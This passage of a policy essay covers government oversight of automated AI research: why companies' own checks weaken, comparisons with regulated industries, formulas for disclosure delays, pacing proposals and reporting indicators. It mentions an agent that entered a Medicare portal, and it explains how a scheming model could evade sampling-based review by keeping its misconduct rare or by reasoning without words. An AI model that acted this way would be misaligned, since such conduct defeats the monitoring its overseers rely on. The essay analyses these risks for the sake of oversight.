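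Disclosure could calm a rival or alarm it. A government cannot reassure anyone about a company's programme if it knows nothing about it, but a public report that AI progress had suddenly tripled might cause the panic it was meant to prevent. GovAI proposes that countries share information about incidents, agree on how to report early warning signs and make clear whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated research. None of this would work unless each government had reliable information about its own companies.

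### Why a company's own checks weaken

A company that noticed problems early and held back could interrupt most of these chains by itself. Its staff will find this harder as AI produces more of the research. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each writing 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people working full-time could read roughly 100 million words a day. The agents would write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read, and if computing capacity kept growing at its recent rate, the ratio would reach a million to one in four years.

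The speed he assumes may be too high, but at a tenth of it the agents would still outpace the readers by about a thousand to one. The number of agents is plausible, since Anthropic was already running more than that in August 2026.

A better objection is that nobody reads everything in a human laboratory either. Managers read summaries and look closely at a sample, which works well for common faults. If one transcript in a hundred contains a particular fault, reading 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding it. But a scheming model would have a strong incentive to keep its misconduct rare, and if a fault appears in one transcript in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 to have the same chance.

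Companies use AI monitors to choose which transcripts people read. At Anthropic, only about 50 flagged transcripts a week reached a person. If the monitor is good, those may be the right ones. But the safety of the research then depends on a second AI system, and Lermen notes that alignment researchers are still trying to build a trustworthy automated overseer. Many monitors also rely on the reasoning that a model writes down. Agents looking for more efficient model designs might adopt one that does much of its reasoning without words, which would leave these monitors less to read.

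People also check less carefully after the first few results turn out to be right, according to research Lermen cites on other kinds of automation. GovAI adds that staff who no longer do the research may lose the expertise they need to recognise a mistake.

Safety work could fall behind even with more AI researchers. An agent can run a test to see whether a model has become better at coding, but there is no comparable score for honesty. For this reason, Lermen expects automation to speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that capabilities may also speed up relative to the company's deliberations and society's ability to respond.

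Faster progress also means that each safety check delays more work. Stix and colleagues imagine a company whose algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year. With AI doing the research, they become nine times as efficient each year, so a year's ordinary progress takes six months. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate, but it doubles the speed of progress, which is roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic's models using a different measure. At that pace, a three-month safety review delays six months' worth of ordinary progress, and managers who would once have accepted the review may look for ways to shorten it.

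Outside inspectors could not read a trillion tokens a day either. The amount of output is mainly a reason to build better monitoring tools or slow the research to a pace people can follow. It is an argument for public oversight only if companies would do too little of either on their own.

### From risk to public oversight

Companies have their own reasons to be careful. A hidden fault can ruin an expensive training run, and their employees would also suffer in a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, believes the company is trying its best. He also puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

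Nearly everyone who would bear the risk he estimates had no part in the decision to take it. Burnham says AI's future must be "shaped by elected governments serving the public", according to 10 Downing Street. Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable, since one person could veto a technology that everyone else wanted. But people accept the risk from aircraft flying over their homes partly because a public authority sets the safety rules, and no public authority does this for research inside an AI company. The argument for oversight still depends on the danger being real, and one employee's estimate is weak evidence of how large it is.

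Even a conscientious company is poorly placed to judge whether it should go ahead, because it would earn most of the profit while other people would bear much of the harm. Developers now decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits, according to Inc. Russia's summary of AISI's letter to the prime minister. A company can also withhold a model from outside testers, as Anthropic did with the British institute in September 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited by LBC. The same month, in a letter published by the UK Parliament, the chair of a committee of MPs asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face incident.

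Competition makes it harder for companies to act on good intentions. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the race between companies was "gambling with our lives". Two companies might each be willing to spend two months examining a new research model if the other did the same, but neither wants to go first because it may lose its lead. A rule that binds both would remove the risk of falling behind each other, but not the risk of falling behind companies that don't have to obey it.

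The lack of market scrutiny is the argument for oversight most specific to internal use. Developers make their products safe partly because dangerous or unreliable ones lose customers and damage their reputations. Stix and colleagues point out that these incentives are weaker for systems that no customer will see. Someone outside the company would have to replace some of the missing scrutiny, which is a good reason to give outsiders information but does not by itself justify giving them a veto.

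The closest thing to an official judgement on these risks is *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, written by the institute's two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to the conclusion Burnham quoted to MPs, they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. According to Inc. Russia, they think automated research could greatly accelerate progress as early as 2027. They also say that they do not know when or by how much, and that scarce computing power, a lack of new training data or AI's poor grasp of ambiguous results could slow it down.

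The letter is persuasive partly because its claims are limited. It draws on better access to the models than most outsiders have had, but many of its figures come from the companies' own estimates. The institute planned to follow the letter with draft voluntary standards, a modest response to such a serious warning. The letter gives the government a strong reason to find out more, but not an equally strong reason to stop the research.

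GovAI ranks the priorities similarly. It asks governments first to get a clear view of automation inside companies, and also to develop ways to slow or constrain it. Senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic are among the authors, so the demand for oversight comes from within the industry as well as from its critics.

### The comparison with other hazardous industries

Stix and colleagues looked for industries in which American regulators control a dangerous product before anyone sells it, and focused on three. A laboratory that wants to keep Ebola virus must first register with the Department of Health and Human Services, submit plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and undergo a security risk assessment by the Attorney General. A company that wants to test a new pesticide needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which considers earlier toxicity tests. A company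 that wants to test a new chemical on a few customers must persuade the EPA that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and must say how much of the chemical it will make and how many people it may expose.

These rules are a reply to the common objection that whatever a company does before selling a product is its own business. A virus can escape from a laboratory that never sells anything, and an AI agent can likewise escape from an internal test.

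The comparison is weaker as an argument for copying the rules. Stix and colleagues chose cases in which regulators already had this power, so their review cannot show how often regulators have it. One of their examples also includes an exception that resembles self-regulation. A manufacturer researching small quantities of a new chemical can assess the health risks itself, as long as it warns the people who may come into contact with the chemical. This exception would be hard to apply to AI, because it is unclear what would count as a small quantity of a model.

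Regulators also know what Ebola does before a laboratory applies to keep it, and toxicity tests have a long track record. But a developer learns what a new AI model can do only after training it, and no accepted test can show that the model is not scheming. The case against automated AI research also still rests mostly on forecasts, whereas Ebola has killed many people.

A pesticide also stays the same after the EPA issues a permit, whereas a one-off permit for a research model would be out of date as soon as the company retrained it. GovAI points instead to the American authorities that supervise banks and nuclear power plants. That comparison fits better because these authorities keep monitoring a business as it changes, though, like the EPA, they have much better established standards to apply than an AI regulator would.

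### Objections to public oversight

Oversight could make a company's methods easier to steal, because describing them to a ministry creates a second place to steal them from. Ministries have security problems too. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. The usual reply is that a government does not need to know how a company trains its models. Collecting training methods or the models themselves would add a serious risk for little benefit, and leaving them out deals with most of the problem. Some evidence about the speed of progress may also be sensitive, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting parts of METR's assessment. An examiner could read such material on the company's premises without taking a copy away.

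Opponents of regulation also fear losing ground to China. If American companies had to pause and Chinese companies did not, the United States could lose part of its lead and the world might be no safer. A duty to report would delay companies much less than a pause, and secrecy won't protect their lead if a rival can steal their technology. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies could tell the government about their internal systems in return for better security and access to energy. Oversight of this kind might help preserve the lead.

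The objection is much harder to answer for limits on the pace of research. GovAI replies that countries should negotiate agreements and prepare ways to verify them in advance. Britain hopes to secure an AI compact among the G20 countries in 2027, but that prospect is little help to a company deciding whether to pause today.

The paperwork would cost frontier developers little. Ten people working full-time on reports would barely affect the costs of a company like OpenAI, whose median researcher uses $2,400 worth of agents a day. Reporting would also take up senior researchers' time, which is harder to replace than money. GovAI would reserve the strongest duties for companies with the most capable AI researchers, which would spare most small firms.

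If automated research would bring forward medical treatments by years, an unnecessary pause would cause deaths. GovAI accepts that governments must weigh this harm against the dangers of the research. That is a good reason to demand strong evidence before stopping research, but it has little bearing on whether a company should disclose what it is doing.

A government could also misuse its powers. GovAI warns that a badly designed system might let it slow down every company except one it favours. Confidential reporting is risky too. If only a president's or prime minister's office receives the reports, the only outsiders who know about a secret programme are the people best placed to take it over. Companies can also influence their overseers. The MPs' committee chair who asked about voluntary commitments was also concerned that the head of a government research agency, a former AI adviser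 to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role.

Sending reports to several bodies, including one that answers to the legislature, would make abuse harder. Courts could review any order to stop work. But each additional recipient could leak the reports, so guarding against abuse this way will make secrets somewhat harder to keep.

The last objection is that governments should not regulate a speculative danger. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) treats the intelligence explosion as one of the promises of the AI boom, and notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Salvaggio also says METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see using AI in research as an ordinary improvement in tools, like replacing paper with spreadsheets.

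The Institute for Progress has milder doubts, about the consequences of automation rather than the trend towards it. Its recommendations are still meant to be "low-regret", which suggests it thinks some measures are worth taking even if the larger fears are wrong. Many researchers are more worried. According to Lermen, 20 of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, though that group was self-selected.

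Suppose a sceptic gives each step in a four-step route to catastrophe a 30% chance, assuming that the previous steps have happened. The chance of all four happening is then just under 1%. These numbers are invented, and someone who chose higher ones could justify almost any precaution. Still, a person can think every step unlikely and arrive at a risk that most governments would not accept from a chemical plant beside a city.

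Salvaggio's suspicion of the companies is also a reason to check what they say. Independent scrutiny could expose them if they are exaggerating automation to impress investors, and would provide a warning if they are right. A sceptic can still object to the cost, or worry that official attention will make the companies' story seem more credible. But the weakness of the existing evidence is not a good reason to avoid collecting better evidence. Before ordering a company to stop its research, a government should have some sign that one of these chains of events has begun, such as a fault that has passed from one model to the next or an attack capability that defenders cannot yet counter.

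## How long a delay in disclosure matters

Suppose a company reports a change in its research three months late. If AI is advancing at its ordinary rate, outsiders have missed three months of progress. If the research is running ten times as fast, they have missed two and a half years' worth. How much a delay matters also depends on how much surprise the outside world can absorb and how long it needs to respond. The calculations here are illustrations. A few of the inputs are measured, and the rest are assumptions that readers can replace with their own.

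### Progress hidden during a delay

The basic formula is:

hidden progress = speed multiplier × disclosure delay

The result is in months of ordinary progress, meaning what the company would have achieved in that many months at its earlier rate.

| Disclosure delay | Multiplier of 1 | Multiplier of 2 | Multiplier of 5 | Multiplier of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 1 month | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
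| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 15 | 30 |
| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 30 | 60 |
| 12 months | 12 | 24 | 60 | 120 |

One event can belong in two rows, because different outsiders learn of it at different times. If a ministry hears within two weeks and newspaper readers hear after six months, a company working at five times the ordinary speed has hidden up to two and a half months of progress, measured at the ordinary speed, from the ministry and two and a half years of it from the readers.

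A multiplier of 2 is closest to METR's estimate for Anthropic, which is the best current evidence but is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's figure for growth on the capability index ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR did the analysis. It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Using METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3, a six-month delay at Anthropic would hide about 8 to 18 months of ordinary progress.

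Delays of this length happen. OpenAI took 83 days to tell an Australian agency that an agent had entered its Medicare portal. A company that took as long to report a speed-up in its research would hide about five and a half months' worth of ordinary progress if the research ran at twice the usual speed, and more than two years' worth at ten times. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a variant of the internal Model 3, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Training of Model 3 finished in August or September, so customers waited two or three months for it. By the release, Anthropic was already using Model 4.

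### What the hidden months mean in capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough measure of how much progress a delay could hide. It has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so a three-month delay could hide about 4 points of progress at ordinary speed and about 37 at ten times that speed, the highest multiplier. The larger figure is close to the 41 points that separate GPT-4, released in March 2023, from GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

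Epoch AI notes that eight points is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A company that disclosed nothing for six months would hide about one improvement of that size at the ordinary rate of progress, or two at double that rate.

Four points is less than the uncertainty in some individual scores. In one of Epoch AI's tables, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. An outsider comparing two models released three months apart might be unable to tell whether anything had changed. The company could have trouble too, because if its progress doubled in speed, three months would add fewer than 4 extra points, which it could easily mistake for noise. So part of any delay is the time the company itself needs to notice the change, and no reporting rule can remove that time.

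The conversion also depends on which growth rate counts as ordinary. Epoch AI puts growth at only 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. With that baseline, three months at ten times the ordinary speed would hide 15 points instead of 37. Epoch AI also found that several curves fit the data about equally well, so it could not give a precise growth rate. A company that reports a multiplier should therefore say which period it is comparing with.

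### When research speeds up during the delay

The first table assumes that the multiplier stays the same while outsiders are waiting. If each generation of agents speeds up work on the next, it will rise. Suppose it starts at s and doubles every T months. After t months it is s × 2^(t/T), and adding up the progress over a delay of d months gives:

hidden progress = s × T ÷ ln 2 × (2^(d/T) − 1)

Here ln 2 is about 0.69. With a starting multiplier of 2, the hidden months of ordinary progress are:

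| Disclosure delay | Constant multiplier | Doubles every 12 months | Doubles every 6 months | Doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 6 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 months | 12 | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| 12 months | 24 | 35 | 52 | 130 |

If the multiplier doubles every three months, a six-month delay hides 26 months of ordinary progress instead of 12. A one-year delay hides more than five times what the simple formula gives. By then the multiplier would have reached 32, far above anything observed, and limits on chips or training time might well have slowed its growth. The 130 months in the last row is therefore better treated as an example of the risk of extrapolating than as a forecast.

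The first row is more useful because over one month it makes almost no difference whether the multiplier is constant or doubles every quarter. Nobody knows the true value of T, but not knowing it is much less dangerous when the delay is short.

Working out T from the estimates published so far would be a mistake. They rose within weeks partly because METR included newer internal models, not necessarily because research had sped up. According to the findings Mowshowitz quotes, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as new data came in, and it was not confident in that conclusion.

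The multiplier could also fall if an early burst of progress fades. The simple formula would then overstate how much progress a long delay hides, and prompt disclosure would matter most at the start.

### The longest tolerable delay

To find out how much delay is too much, one has to say what the outside world can cope with. Let L be the number of months of unseen ordinary progress that institutions can absorb without serious harm, using the defences and procedures they already have. Let R be the number of months they need to respond once they know. Progress continues while they respond, so the total is s × (delay + R). Keeping this below L gives:

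longest tolerable delay = L ÷ s − R

If L is 6, the results are:

| Time needed to respond | Multiplier of 1 | Multiplier of 2 | Multiplier of 5 | Multiplier of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 5.5 months | 2.5 months | 3 weeks | 3 days |
| 1 month | 5 months | 2 months | 6 days | 12 days too late |
| 3 months | 3 months | No delay | 1.8 months too late | 2.4 months too late |
| 6 months | No delay | 3 months too late | 4.8 months too late | 5.4 months too late |

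"Too late" means that even a report on the day of the event would not leave enough time. At five times the ordinary speed, institutions that need three months to respond would have to start 1.8 months before the event. A company can give that much notice of something it plans, such as a large training run or a decision to let agents work without supervision. Because it can't give notice of a surprise, institutions have to prepare their response to surprises beforehand, so that R is short when the news arrives.

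A rising multiplier shrinks the margin further. If it starts at 2 and doubles every three months, institutions use up their six months of tolerance after about 2.3 months instead of 3. If institutions take one month to respond, the tolerable delay falls from two months to about 1.3.

Nobody has measured L, and six months is just a convenient value. L also differs from one danger to another. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that AI's abilities in cyberattack and cyberdefence double about every five months. Six months of unseen progress would then slightly more than double those abilities. A bank with a large security team might cope with that, but a small hospital with old software might not. If L is only two months, a multiplier of 2 leaves one month for both disclosure and response.

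R is easier to study because institutions have responded to AI news before. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's examination of Anthropic took about eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. At twice the ordinary speed, Anthropic would have made about five months of ordinary progress in that time. If L is 6, a government would have only two weeks left to hear the results and act. At ten times the ordinary speed, Anthropic would have made more than two years of ordinary progress before the examiners finished.

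Building the capacity to respond can take far longer. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how to govern very powerful AI, assumes that governments may have too little time to prepare if they wait until the uncertainty clears. The formula supports this view at high multipliers. Once R is larger than L ÷ s, faster reporting can't make up the difference, and governments have to lower R by preparing, raise L by strengthening defences, or lower s by slowing the research.

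### What earlier knowledge could change

Earlier knowledge, however alarming, has value only if it can change a decision. It can also be useful by leading someone not to act. A government that can see a rumoured speed-up is false has less reason to rush through a bad law, such as the broad ban on new data centres that IFP fears could follow a public backlash.

The quickest useful response is probably tighter security. A company can cut the number of people and agents with access to a model within days, and intelligence agencies can start watching for attempts to steal it. IFP expects internal models to become more attractive to foreign spies, rival companies and even AI agents as companies automate more of their research. Nobody can undo the theft of a model, so a warning is much less useful a week after the theft than a week before. Protecting a data centre against a determined state takes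 much longer, which is why IFP wants the US government to agree on security guidelines and test them in one of its own facilities now.

Outside tests take weeks or months if the examiners start from nothing, and less time if they already have access and know the company's systems. IFP recommends letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, place its own staff inside frontier developers. Those staff could then begin checking an early report the day they received it.

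Defensive patching has the widest range of response times. Services Australia took five days to confirm the weakness in its Medicare portal after OpenAI reported it, but repairing the software that much of the economy depends on would take years. One proposal that IFP supports, Operation Patchlight, would spend three years using AI to find and fix flaws in open-source code. Another would translate critical code into a safer programming language by 2030. Disclosure can't realistically be sped up enough to give defenders time for either project, so they have to begin without waiting for a warning. IFP argues that if the world's software had been secure and quick to patch, the US government would not have needed to restrict Claude Mythos.

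Defenders patching software also have to consider how soon someone less careful will have the same abilities. IFP estimates that Chinese models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best American ones by about eight months. It expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy something like Mythos widely by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare when it wrote its report. If a developer kept such a model secret for four months, defenders would lose half of the eight-month lead. Epoch AI puts the average lag for open models at four months, in which case the same delay would leave defenders no time. Estimates vary even more widely in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Most of the assessments it reviewed held either that China already had such abilities or that it would have them in slightly under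 a year.

Governments can also restrict a model. In 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities (Fortune, 2026). These cases suggest that officials can act quickly when they already have a suitable legal power. But both measures limited who could use a model, and restricting customers does not by itself slow research inside the company. In July the office of US Rep. Lieu published a call for mandatory standards and a "kill switch". Such an emergency power would shorten R if Congress had already passed it and someone had decided in advance when to use it.

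### Pacing the research

Controlling the speed of automated research became a prominent idea in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories see a real risk that capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems, and they say industry, governments and society may therefore need "the option to buy time". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

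The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated research, because those tools do not yet exist. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause. In the formula's terms, they wanted governments to shorten R before the multiplier rises. They also thought competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as a consensus among the people building the technology. Early disclosure to a company's own managers is therefore not enough, since they may see the danger and still feel unable to act on it.

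The letter is short and leaves most of the hard questions open. IFP notes that the letter gives no specific evidence for its claims and that many different policies could satisfy its request. In a reply quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, one reader called the letter's account of how to use the time "a little vague" and wanted the time spent on making interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, much better.

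IFP's own plan is more definite. It has two parts:

1. The government works out which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and sets thresholds for them after careful analysis.
2. If a company crosses a threshold, the government gives it incentives to move chips and staff from that research to other work. The company could serve more customers and build new applications, or it could work on making further automation safer, by improving the models or by strengthening society's defences.

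Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP wants to prevent weekly or daily jumps as large as the one from Mythos. It suggests that CAISI write the guidelines with companies and outside experts. It sees most of the benefit in the planning itself, because officials and companies would have thought about what to do the day after an explosive gain in capabilities. IFP is not certain that pacing would have more benefits than drawbacks, and it does not argue that current levels of automation justify it.

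The plan's main strength is that governments and companies would have the longest arguments in advance. If agreeing on a response takes two of the three months that institutions need, having an agreement ready cuts R from three months to one. At twice the ordinary speed, with L at 6, the tolerable delay then rises from nothing to two months. At five times the speed, even immediate disclosure would be too late without the agreement, and the tolerable delay with it is only six days, so the plan would also have to slow the research. Reducing the multiplier from 5 to 2 would lengthen the total window from about five weeks to three months.

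Moving staff to work on products could speed up the research that the plan is meant to slow, because a company that learns to serve customers with half the computing power can also run twice as many research agents on the same chips. Chips moved to serving customers, however, are no longer available for experiments, so the plan would probably work better if its incentives concentrated on chips.

The other difficulty is finding something to measure. In November OpenAI published internal figures for perplexity and proposed it as a common measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It covers only the first stage of training, and companies that divide text into different units get different scores, as Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* explains. A company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models improved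 quickly in later training.

International agreement is the slowest option. IFP thinks the United States could enforce limits at home with existing legal tools, but these would not bind Chinese companies. With today's technology, a reliable agreement between countries would probably require large-scale inspections or closing data centres. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on better ways of checking compliance. A few months' notice of an acceleration would be too little time to negotiate a treaty, but it could be enough to send a warning or an explanation through an existing channel. IFP wants the United States and China to use their AI dialogue to draft guidelines before they need them.

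### Where the calculation could mislead

A capability index does not measure danger. Epoch AI calls a score on its index "an abstract number" and translates it into expected results on particular benchmarks. On some benchmarks, a few index points make the difference between mostly failing and mostly passing. Three months of hidden progress at ordinary speed could therefore be harmless in general and still make a model able to break into a certain kind of system. A company could also gain 10 points in secret without being able to do much more outside the laboratory. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

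Slow adoption may also reduce the surprise. Organisations take time to learn how to use a new model, and Naam's comparison of benchmarks with work inside OpenAI and Google suggests that benchmark gains arrive well before practical results. This could add many months to L for jobs and the wider economy. Slow adoption gives much less protection against theft or an escaped agent, because a single attacker can use a model without waiting for others to adopt it. It also doesn't slow research inside the company, where staff already know the model well.

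Early reports will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a dangerous acceleration has a 2% chance of beginning in any three-month period. An indicator detects it 90% of the time, but also gives a false alarm in 10% of the periods when no acceleration has begun. About five of every six alarms would then be false. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever the event is rare and the measurement noisy. Officials who had halted research after several false alarms would probably ignore the next alarm.

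Waiting for better data reduces false alarms, which is a good reason for some delay but a weaker reason to tell no one. An uncertain report can justify modest steps that are easy to reverse, such as more testing or tighter access, while a government waits for stronger evidence before ordering anything more disruptive. The formula applies to each step separately, because R is much smaller for a quick security check than for a negotiated slowdown.

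Some delays also protect people, such as the time a company takes to fix a security weakness before describing it. Disclosure can do other harm that the formula leaves out. If Anthropic was right that the evidence it redacted from METR's report could help other developers, publishing it would raise the multiplier at those companies.

That reasoning applies to methods much more than to results. A company can disclose that its research is going twice as fast without explaining why, as Anthropic allowed METR to do. When OpenAI published its perplexity figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. A reason to delay publication also doesn't justify delaying a confidential report to a government.

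### When months are harmless and when weeks are too long

A delay of several months does little harm when research is moving at close to its usual speed and the news would not change what anyone does. For example, if the share of research that AI leads rises from 26% to 30% but the pace of progress stays the same, the public loses little by learning of it in the next quarter. If L is 6 months and the response time is one month, outsiders could wait five months for such a figure.

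At twice the ordinary speed, the same assumptions allow a delay of two months. That is a reasonable working limit for telling a government about routine changes at a company like Anthropic today, if the government can respond within a month. If it needs three months, any delay is too long even now. If the speed reaches five times the ordinary rate, a month's delay is too long for nearly any response worth making.

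The multiplier hardly matters for some events. When someone steals an internal model, or an agent breaks into another organisation's systems, the damage can begin at once, and the people affected need to hear within hours or days. The same is true when a company finds that a model can carry out attacks that defenders cannot stop, but it should tell the defenders well before the public.

The start of full automation should also be disclosed faster than current research speeds would suggest, because research effort could jump suddenly and one month's speed would no longer be a safe guide to the next. Suppose a company's research has been running at twice the ordinary speed, so it waits two months to report that it has fully automated. If its speed rose to ten times the ordinary rate on the first day, the company would have hidden 20 months of ordinary progress instead of 4. A government that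 needs even one month to respond would have to know about the company's plan to automate before the company carried it out.

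## What a company would need to report, to whom and how often

A government that wants warning before a company fully automates its research needs to ask it for specific information. If the government asks only how automated the research is, the company could truthfully answer that AI writes nearly all of its code, or that people still make every important decision. Researchers have therefore proposed indicators, which are quantities that a company measures regularly so that outsiders can follow them over time. Any of these indicators can be misleading when looked at alone.

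### Six indicators

The share of research led by AI is the most direct indicator, but it depends on what counts as a task. Suppose in one week agents lead 40 coding jobs that would have taken a person an hour each, while people make ten design decisions that take four hours each. AI has led 80% of the tasks but 50% of the work measured in hours. Economists often use O*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, to study what AI can automate, but Epoch AI finds O*NET's task descriptions far too broad to track AI research. Without a shared list of tasks, two companies with identical laboratories could publish very different shares.

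The share could also stay flat even though agents have taken over everything researchers did a year ago, if automation keeps creating new work for people. Toner and colleagues suggest recording which tasks the research involves and estimating the fraction of improvements for which an AI system would deserve to be first author. That estimate would show more about who has the ideas, though researchers would have to agree on who deserved the credit.

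The pace of capability gains is closer to what outsiders most want to know. Besides benchmark scores, a company can track how much computing power it needs to train a model to a fixed level of accuracy in predicting text. If a result that took 100 units of computing last year now takes 25, training has become four times as efficient. Neither measure shows why progress sped up. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, Institute for Progress, 2026) calls for companies to break the gains down by source, such as better data, better algorithms or more training after the first stage. The report also found that measurements can conflict. In August 2026 Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up.

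The share of computing power given to AI-directed experiments shows how far a company's leaders trust the agents' judgement, because chips are scarce and someone has to decide whose ideas get them. But "directed" is ambiguous. If an agent proposes 50 experiments and a researcher picks five, the company could count those five as directed by the agent or by the researcher. The share can also rise because agents waste chips on bad ideas.

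Human time per result should fall as agents take over the work. A company could calculate it by dividing staff hours by the number of improvements it accepts. If researchers spend 3,200 hours on 40 improvements, each takes 80 hours. But if agents split each improvement into four smaller ones, the figure drops to 20 hours for the same work. It also drops if people stop checking the work. A simpler measure is how long agents usually run before a person steers them, which could be seconds or days.

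AI's role in high-stakes decisions needs its own indicator because these decisions are too few to affect a count of tasks much. They include starting a full-scale training run, changing a safety test and giving agents access to more chips. A company could list these decisions in advance, then record who proposed each one, who approved it and how often a person overruled the AI system. Even if a person approved every decision, the record would not show whether they had considered it carefully.

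The gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one shows how much progress outsiders cannot see, and Toner and colleagues consider it one of the easier indicators to collect. A wide gap can mean that the company is hoarding its best model or that it is testing the model properly before release. A narrow gap doesn't prove that little of the company's research is automated, since it might sell customers the same agent that does its research.

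Benchmarks are less realistic than records of what happens inside a company, but they can give earlier warning, because an AI system has to be able to do a job before anyone can rely on it. Hiring figures are realistic but may come too late, since a company could sideline its researchers long before it laid anyone off. A useful report would therefore contain both test results and records of actual use.

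### OpenAI's pretraining measure

The perplexity score that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed as a common measure in November 2026 works the same way whether people or AI systems do the research. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* contains his argument and the company's own scores. To test a model, researchers give it unfamiliar text and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The score, called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

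log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

OpenAI's main test set is a fixed sample of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, those scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. A later model with a score of about 0.76, or 47%, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further large changes in ability between scores of 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

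He wants developers to agree on a score that none will go beyond until they can monitor their models well enough. One possible condition for going beyond it is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. He proposed neither an initial limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

The score would be a poor guide by itself. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being released almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI's models learned to reason at length, which greatly improved their abilities without lowering their perplexity. A regulator who watched only this number would have missed most of the company's progress. The scores then improved steeply in 2026, but Pachocki attributes most of that to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation.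 A sudden improvement would therefore give a regulator reason to ask questions, but it wouldn't show whether AI had caused it.

Microsoft divides text into the same tokens as OpenAI, so the two companies' scores are comparable. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran the same test on its MAI-2 Base model and reported 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Anthropic had not published a score, and Mowshowitz points out that securities law might make it hard to do so before 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale ends. The score also has an unknown lower limit, because nobody can predict every token. Near that limit the score would barely move, even if each small improvement brought a large gain in ability. These problems matter less when a company follows its own score over time, which is probably the best use of the score now.

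### Four categories of disclosure

Outsiders also need to know how a company supervises its models, because the speed of its progress doesn't show how good its safeguards are. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) divides the information into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Benefit of disclosure | Risk of disclosure |
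|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on AI research tests; share of computing used to run internal models; differences from public models | Early signs of fast progress or a dangerous new ability | Rivals learn the company's plans and may race harder |
| Usage | Kinds of task; time agents run unsteered; share of training changes that an expert reviews | Some idea of how far a fault could spread | Rivals learn how the company works; weak supervision brings bad publicity |
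| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; tests for misbehaviour | Evidence that safeguards work, and a chance for experts to find weaknesses | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to evade the safeguards |
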